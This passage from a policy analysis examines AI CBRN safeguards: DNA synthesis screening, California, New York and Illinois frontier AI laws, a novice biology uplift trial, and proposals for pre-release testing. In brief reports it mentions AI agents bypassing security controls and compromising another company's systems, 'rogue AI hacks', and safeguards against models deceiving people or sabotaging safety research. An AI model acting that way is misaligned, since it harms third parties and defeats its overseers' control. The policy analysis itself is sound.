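The usual candidate for C is China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a technological lead will last, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer. He replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, that good rules often help innovation, and that deregulation would make biological weapons accessible to more people.

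Abiri is mainly concerned with rivalry between nations, and his points support common rules less well when the rivals are companies. If Chinese models are close behind, customers of a slower American developer can switch to them. And if regulation costs companies little, they need less protection from rivals that avoid it. His point about security is stronger here, because an American developer that helps someone make a pathogen does not protect the United States from China.

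A government can also reach foreign developers by regulating what they sell within its borders, as the EU's AI Act does. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American market-access requirements could lead foreign DNA suppliers to screen their orders without a treaty. Such requirements work less well for AI models whose weights people can download for free, because their developers may have no sales to lose.

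### The charge that incumbents want to burden their rivals

Large companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. This is a reasonable worry for AI, since a filter that costs a large developer 0.3% of its revenue could cost a small one 15%. The large developer might willingly pay $3 million a year if the requirement drove a competitor out of the market.

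A firm's support for a common rule doesn't show its motive. In the two-firm example, a careful firm with a careless rival earns 84. A common rule raises the careful firm's earnings to 97 and lowers the rival's from 103 to 97. The careful firm would therefore ask for the rule whether it wanted to prevent an attack or cared only about its market share.

The specific provisions a company supports are better evidence of its motives. A company that wants to reduce risk should accept exemptions for small developers whose models have no dangerous capabilities. It should also accept duties it does not already meet, including inspection by people it has not chosen. A company that wants to keep competitors out would resist the exemptions. Once the rule is in force, researchers can check whether small developers left the market and whether misuse became harder. If small developers left and misuse was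 no harder, the charge that the company wanted to keep competitors out would look justified.

OpenAI does fairly well on the first of these tests. In September 2026 it backed a key provision of the proposed FRONTIER Act that would require leading AI companies to use independent evaluators, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain* (2026). Because the duty would apply only to leading companies, it would do little to keep out start-ups. But OpenAI already pays outsiders to test its models, so the provision may require little new of it.

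### Screening of synthetic DNA orders

The DNA synthesis industry has faced a similar problem for about twenty years. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised suppliers, and some of that DNA could help someone recreate a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can screen orders by comparing them with sequences from known threats and by checking who the customer is and why they want the DNA. As with AI safeguards, the supplier pays for the screening, and most of the benefit goes to others.

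Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2006, seven companies formed a consortium to harmonise their biosecurity practices, and they also hoped to secure sensible regulation before anything bad happened (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

Nucleic acid suppliers that screened orders took on costs that others avoided. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, warn that suppliers that screen may struggle to match the prices of those that don't, and may lose customers who want fast delivery and few questions. *Safety by design* states that firms put themselves at an economic disadvantage by screening when no law requires it.

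*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of only £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a DNA customer has a legitimate purpose. But the price of DNA has been falling while labour costs have risen, as *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* points out, so each check takes a larger share of the sale. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that suppliers must either hire experts in several fields or keep paying for commercial software. Free screening programs now exist, which should help small suppliers most. AI filters have become cheaper, so the DNA industry's experience probably overstates the burden of filtering on AI developers.

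The disadvantage did not stop most suppliers from screening. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automated method that was faster and cheaper than the existing practice but less thorough. Critics attacked it, and the companies withdrew it within months. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and the J. Craig Venter Institute reported in 2015 that compliance was widespread. So reputation and industry pressure can sustain a standard for years, at least among companies that care about their standing in the field.

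Voluntary screening had two weaknesses that AI safeguards share. Customers and governments couldn't easily verify a supplier's claims, and suppliers disagreed about what to block. A cautious supplier could lose legitimate customers, while a permissive one could face penalties if officials later took a stricter view. Beal and Alexanian argue that this uncertainty gives suppliers a reason to oppose strong enforcement, and they propose that regulators enforce only where experts agree. Members of one working group agreed on how to classify 76.4% of sequences and disagreed about 5.1%. The rest were too poorly studied to classify. An AI rule could likewise start with requests that nearly every expert would refuse.

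Beal and Alexanian want industry to lead the work on standards, partly because companies have an incentive to identify harmless sequences that customers should be able to buy freely. That role also gives companies influence over the rules that will bind them, and Hopkins lists regulatory capture among the main risks. Beal and Alexanian acknowledge the commercial motive, writing that once most suppliers meet the standard, enforcement gives those suppliers an advantage over competitors that neglected biosecurity.

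### Where mandatory screening stands

The United States now has a DNA screening requirement with penalties, but it applies only to people and organisations that take federal life sciences funding. A 2024 framework would have made federally funded researchers buy from suppliers that declared their own compliance. President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within months, but the White House did not issue it until 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how the new policy works.

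Recipients of federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A recipient that violates it can immediately lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Few universities would risk that to save money on DNA, even if they thought they were unlikely to be caught.

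Detection will depend on NIST, whose duties under the policy are subject to available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that the funding would come in time, 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use.

A supplier that sells only to privately funded customers is in Firm C's position, with no duty to screen and little reason to pay for it. According to NTI, the policy's preamble acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. NTI thinks a rule based on funding can reduce this disadvantage but not remove it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will start screening all their customers anyway. Many may do so, since one system is simpler to run than two, but the policy does not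 require it.

Only Congress can close the gap nationwide with a lasting law. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a Senate bill from January 2026, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in the United States to screen its orders and verify customers who want dangerous sequences. A House bill on DNA synthesis security, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants Congress to combine the House and Senate proposals and pass them early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

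Mandatory screening of DNA synthesis orders has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter, presents it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI executives were asking for a rule whose costs would fall on another industry, so their signatures are little evidence of what they would accept for themselves. The DNA companies would have to comply, but they would also benefit because their less careful competitors would have to comply too.

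In a separate legislative campaign in September, OpenAI backed three bipartisan bills, according to Reuters: the Web of Biological Data Act, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act and the Scale Biology Act. The company said the bills would help prevent AI from increasing the threat of biological weapons. Reuters did not describe any of them as a screening mandate, and judging by their titles, the first two seem to be about research data.

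Other countries are no further ahead. The United Kingdom relies on voluntary guidance. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act would legally require screening, but lawmakers were still considering it in June 2026. A 2024 international standard sets screening requirements, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. A mandate in one country could therefore send some buyers to cheaper suppliers abroad, as *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns.

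Even people working to expand screening do not expect every supplier to adopt it soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through. That secrecy could make the remaining gap harder to exploit, but it would not help a supplier that pays for screening while a competitor does not.

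## Laws that make developers publish and follow a safety framework

The lightest binding rule lets developers choose their own safeguards. Each developer must publish a safety framework, and the state can penalise it for breaking the framework or lying about it. California enacted such a law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. These laws make a large developer's published policy binding, but the developer still decides most of what goes into it.

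### What the three laws require

The other two states borrowed much of California's law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant risks and need a further law.

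A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten matters. Five of them directly concern CBRN weapons: how the developer sets its capability thresholds, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches one, how it reviews those safeguards before release, how it uses outside testers, and how it secures the model's weights. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

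With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact details to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. Redaction makes sense for CBRN tests, whose details could help an attacker, but it can also prevent outsiders from checking the developer's conclusions. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

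The three laws apply to the same developers and differ mainly in the following ways.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles each matter | Describes the developer's approach |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
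| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says the three laws share a "core regulatory template", so a developer can probably meet most of their requirements with a single framework.

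The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the final one. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Its maximum penalties were ten times those in the final law, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not include the ban on risky releases.

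New York kept two features that California lacks. It requires detailed frameworks, and, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, it creates a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. That office could matter more than the penalties if it uses its power to say how specific a framework has to be.

Illinois added an audit requirement in SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, describes any material failure to comply and assesses the developer's internal controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI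 Safety Law*, suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028.

This audit checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises a filter on biology questions, the auditor can find out whether the filter was running but does not have to judge whether it is good enough. If the developer never promised a filter, the auditor has no commitment to check.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

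The framework covers only what the law calls catastrophic risk, which the three states define in nearly identical terms. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

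The minimum of 50 people is lower than the 100 that the State Senate set in New York's first version, but it still excludes some attacks. A chemical attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not count unless it also did $1 billion of damage. Five attacks that killed 20 people each would not count either, even if the same model had helped with all of them, because the definition treats each incident separately. Biological weapons fit the definition better because a single release of a contagious pathogen can harm thousands of people.

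The laws don't define "expert-level assistance". The natural reading is help as good as an expert would give, including guiding novices through work they could not otherwise do. A developer could instead read it as help that would be useful to an expert. Far fewer models would then count, and the developer could set its threshold much higher.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. It would be odd to hold a developer responsible for something anyone can read in a library, but the exclusion creates a problem when a model only gathers and explains what others have published.

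If a user asks such a model for a passage from a standard textbook, the exclusion plainly applies. If the user asks it to combine thirty scientific papers into one plan that a beginner could follow, the resulting plan isn't public, even though every fact in it is. If the user describes a failed experiment and asks what went wrong, the answer may rest entirely on published knowledge, but nobody has published an answer to that question.

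The exclusion could be read to cover all three answers, because each piece of information is available somewhere, or to cover only the first. The second reading seems better, because the words "in a substantially similar form" would add little if the form didn't matter, and the CBRN part of the definition is about assistance, which is more than information.

In the croissant example, every tip the pastry chef gives may be in some cookbook, so the narrow reading would count none of the chef's uplift as a risk. No court appears to have considered which reading is correct, and until one settles the question, each developer will choose a reading when it sets its own thresholds.

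The exclusion requires the public source to be something other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model's answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot already gives the same one. But if people post enough chatbot answers on ordinary websites, developers could point to those websites instead.

### Two developers that both comply

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, release equally capable models that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. In its framework, Alder promises to run a filter on every conversation about biology, have people review flagged accounts within 24 hours, and test the filter every month. Birch promises to train its models to refuse dangerous requests and to consider further safeguards where appropriate. Both companies publish their frameworks, do what they promised and describe their test results honestly, so both comply with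 SB 53.

Then a software fault switches off Alder's filter for three days. Suppose 10,000 dangerous requests a year get past each model's trained refusals, and Alder's filter normally stops 99% of them. Alder lets through about 180 requests that year, about 80 of them during the fault. Birch lets through all 10,000, but only Alder has violated its framework. Alder faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and a court might find more than one violation.

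So the law requires both Alder and Birch to disclose their policies and keep their promises, but the public gets very different protection from each. The law also gives Alder a reason to promise less. Alder could replace its three specific promises with a sentence about proportionate safeguards and keep its filter, which would leave the public no less safe at first. If Alder then dropped the filter a year later, it would not be breaking its framework, and the Attorney General would have a much weaker case.

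The financial incentive is probably modest. Suppose Alder makes ten specific promises, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the state finds out about one failure in four. Even at California's maximum fine, the average cost is $125,000 a year, at most 0.025% of the revenue of a company large enough for the framework duty to apply. Bad publicity and legal fees could easily cost more. A company might also make strict promises to reassure customers or staff. Still, none of this gives Birch a reason to promise more.

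New York's requirement for detail should make vague frameworks harder to defend, but it does less about weak ones. Birch could describe in detail how it trains its models to refuse, and state that it has no other safeguards. The ban on misleading statements has a similar limit. Birch would take a legal risk if it advertised strong biological safeguards, but it could avoid that risk by not making the claim.

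Alder can also weaken its framework openly. SB 53 requires it to justify a material change but doesn't require the justification to be good, so "Our competitors don't do this" would apparently suffice. The duty still has some value, because under SB 53 a developer that narrowed its security standard just before a release, as Anthropic did in 2025, would have to consider whether the change was material and, if so, justify it publicly.

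New York's original ban on unreasonable risk would have treated the two companies differently. If releasing such a model with no filter was unreasonable, Birch would have broken the law however little its framework promised. But someone, probably a court, would have had to decide what was unreasonable without an agreed measure of how much protection a model needs. Developers would have been less certain of what the law required.

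For competition between the two, the laws as enacted change almost nothing, except that Alder now carries a small legal risk that Birch avoids.

### The first test of SB 53

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for a model with this rating, to stop it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

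OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the framework's wording was clear.

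A similar dispute could easily arise over a biology threshold, although this one was not about CBRN weapons. A rival whose framework had no such trigger could not have faced this accusation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: a company adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed and tells the truth about it.

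California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine appears to have followed. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) described his office's new AI accountability programme and its investigation of xAI, but that case concerned sexualised images produced by xAI's chatbot, not the company's safety framework. The Attorney General may still enforce SB 53, but he would probably struggle to discover most violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

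Whistleblowers may be the best of these sources. Kodama and Chen explain that California protects any employee in the state who reports a reasonable belief that their employer has broken its published safety policy. If an engineer knew that Alder's filter was off for three days and told the Attorney General, the law would protect them from retaliation. An engineer at Birch could report only that the company had no filter, which isn't a violation.

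The frameworks published by mid-2026 suggest that SB 53 has not yet brought developers to a common standard. Five months after the law took effect, xAI's framework still did not link crossing a risk threshold to any decision about releasing a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. OpenAI's framework still set no High or Critical threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, although the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both. OpenAI may well comply even so, because the law requires developers to describe their approach to thresholds, and OpenAI has explained why it leaves these out.

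### The case for starting with transparency

Supporters of SB 53 never claimed that it would make safeguards equal. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as building on the group's "trust, but verify" approach (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Center for AI Safety calls SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 but agrees that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks (*California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, AI Safety Newsletter).

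AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The history of AI filters gives this some support. A law written in early 2025 around the filters of the time might have locked in a costly method a year before a much cheaper one appeared. A law can avoid this by specifying a result instead of a method, but then regulators need a reliable way to test for that result.

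There is also a political argument for weak laws, since the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed while those close to existing industry practice have passed. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

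Supporters can also reply that once Alder's and Birch's frameworks are public, journalists, investors and legislators can compare them, and Birch has to explain why it does so much less. If the disclosures show that most large developers filter biology questions at a reasonable cost, legislators can also require the rest to do the same without guessing whether it is practical.

The laws provide for some of this learning. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. New York's new office must publish an annual report from 2028 and may recommend changes to the RAISE Act. Within a year, Illinois required the outside check that California had left optional, although its auditors will check compliance and not the strength of the safeguards.

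Public pressure is a less certain benefit. It worked fairly well on DNA suppliers that cared about their reputation, and it would probably work on Anthropic or Google. But a company that already accepts failing grades from safety reviewers is less likely to mind another unfavourable comparison.

### The case that these laws are too weak

Critics think the states gave away too much. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. This suggests that the final text reflects what the companies would accept as well as what the experts advised, though it doesn't prove that the lost provisions were good.

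SB 53's rules on reporting incidents show this weakness. They define a critical safety incident mostly by harm that has already happened. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If someone gets real help from a model with a biological weapon but is arrested before using it, that doesn't seem to count. Yet a regulator would learn most about CBRN safeguards from these events. The European Union's Code of Practice, by contrast, gives developers five days to report stolen weights, according to Kodama and Chen.

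SB 53 has already failed to cover an incident outside biology, a hack involving OpenAI's AI, as Pho (2026) reported in September in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law generally doesn't count a break-in as a critical safety incident if it injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that showed a much higher risk of catastrophe. Senator Wiener now regards the narrower law as a mistake.

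California's politicians are already seeking further rules. In December 2026 the Attorney General and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that other new bills would provide for independent oversight of frontier developers, though a draft federal law would block state rules on AI model development for three years.

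Supporters of transparency could point to these bills as the next step they had hoped for. But a lawyer quoted by Newsweek attributed the change in mood to falling public trust and a series of accidents, including one in which hundreds of AI agents bypassed security controls and compromised another company's systems. She did not mention anything developers had disclosed in their frameworks.

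## Mandatory evaluation before release

A transparency law lets Birch choose its own tests and safeguards. Mandatory evaluation would take away the choice of tests. Before Birch could release a model to the public, a government body or government-approved tester would examine it for dangerous capabilities and, under most proposals, try to get past its safeguards. The United States has no such requirement yet, although several large developers voluntarily let the government test their models.

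The effect of a mandatory test depends on the legal consequences of its result. The law could require a developer only to have its model tested and let officials see the findings ("test and report"). It could also make the developer publish the findings and explain what it did about them ("test and respond"). Or it could ban the release of a model that fails ("test and pass").

Suppose a tester sends Alder's and Birch's products 1,000 dangerous requests each, of a kind that trained refusals fail to stop. Alder's filter lets 10 through. Birch has no filter, so all 1,000 get through. Under a test-and-report rule, officials learn this and Birch releases its model on schedule. Under a test-and-respond rule, Birch must also publish the figure and explain why it released the model anyway, which could drive customers away and would help anyone who sued it after an attack. Under a test-and-pass rule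 that allows at most 50 requests through, Birch has to build a filter before it can release the model.

Only a pass mark would stop Birch from gaining business by protecting the public less. Even then, the two companies wouldn't be equal, because Alder could weaken its filter until 50 requests got through, and if it chose not to, it alone would pay for the extra protection.

### How testers run a CBRN evaluation

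Evaluators start with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they already know and what they are trying to make. The scenario determines which results matter. A model that saves a trained virologist a month of work may be useless to a beginner, so a test designed around beginners would miss the danger.

Next they ask the model sets of questions, usually using a version that has not been trained to refuse. They keep the questions unpublished so that the model cannot have learned the answers in training. Question sets are cheap and quick to use, and a regulator could give the same one to every developer's model. But models become too capable for them, as they have for OpenAI's virology questions, and regulators cannot use a test that every model passes to identify which models need stronger safeguards.

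Evaluators also need a human baseline, because a score means little until people have taken the same test. ChatGPT Agent beat the human baseline on the virology questions but not on the protocol questions, so a regulator that used only one set could have judged the model better or worse than the experts, depending on the set.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, that many people use evaluation scores to judge how much a model would help a novice, even though experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

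An uplift trial deals with this by testing people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model, give both groups the same harmless task that resembles part of the dangerous one, and compare how many in each group succeed. This is the only step that measures uplift directly, and it is by far the slowest.

The last step is to test the safeguards on the product as customers would get it, with its filters on. Testers try to extract forbidden help and count how often they succeed. A short test can easily miss a flaw. If a filter lets through 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 100 attempts still has a 37% chance of seeing none succeed. Making 300 attempts cuts that chance to about 5%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so even a long run of failed attempts is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

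### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on uplift comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using such models. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

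Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received no instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

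Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Measured as the difference in success rates, as in the croissant example, the AI's uplift was about minus 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on narrower measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

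Several things seem to have limited the benefit. The models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn laboratory technique better by watching it. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

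The trial is less reassuring than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. The tasks were also easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but people with more practice at using AI might have benefited more from it.

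The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Nine months after that release, the trial, the largest made public, still could not rule out that the models gave novices meaningful help. This supports treating uncertain cases with caution, and it means that a law requiring safeguards only after uplift is proven would hardly ever apply.

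Newer models may help more. Most participants in Anthropic's bacteriophage exercise thought they had needed Claude Mythos 5.2 to finish in time, but such opinions are a poor substitute for a comparison group. During the 2025 trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

### What the United States does now

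Federal testing is voluntary, and developers can stop taking part. The government's tester is CAISI, which the administration recently renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the companies that let it test models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

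On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model's score makes it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An unsigned draft had set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Under the order, nothing in its section on frontier models may be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

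The order adds very little to CBRN safeguards. Its threshold depends on hacking ability alone, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The most capable models tend to be good at both, and the government could also use its 30 days to test them for biology, but the order does not require this. The order's main contribution is administrative. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls it "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a government-run review period before release. Congress could later make that review compulsory and extend it to biology.

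The administration finished a framework for carrying out the order by its August deadline but kept it private. Axios reported that officials would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), and a day later that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Reporters learned that it would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

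Later that month, on 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a broader voluntary accord with Trump, who called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law. However, an auditor could approve a company's controls without trying to get dangerous help from its model.

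Meanwhile, CAISI has become weaker. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November it still was not publishing its research, had no permanent director and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that a White House official said CAISI's leaders were being brought closer to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some observers hope the change will bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear that officials will alter or suppress its findings.

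Losing the public reports matters more for common rules than who supervises the staff. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models is one of the few cases where one tester gave several companies' models the same requests and published the results.

### Four proposals for a compulsory test

At least four proposals would replace this voluntary system. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order. Sexton (2026) argues for a stricter test in *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks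 to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

| Proposal | Who tests | What follows a bad result | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | A report, and evidence for Congress | The developer, if it has taken part |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The developer publishes the findings and its response | The developer |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | No release | The government or the verifier |
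| Cantwell's principles | Government and third parties | Undecided | Undecided |

The Risk Evaluation Act is a form of test and report. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, could demand a model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a covered model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which should deter companies far better than SB 53's fines. But the bill sets no penalty for a poor result. Birch could submit a model that lets through all 1,000 dangerous requests and still sell it. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so it is fair to describe the bill as a way to gather the evidence needed to set a pass mark.

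OpenAI's plan would require CAISI to test the most capable models and their safeguards before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

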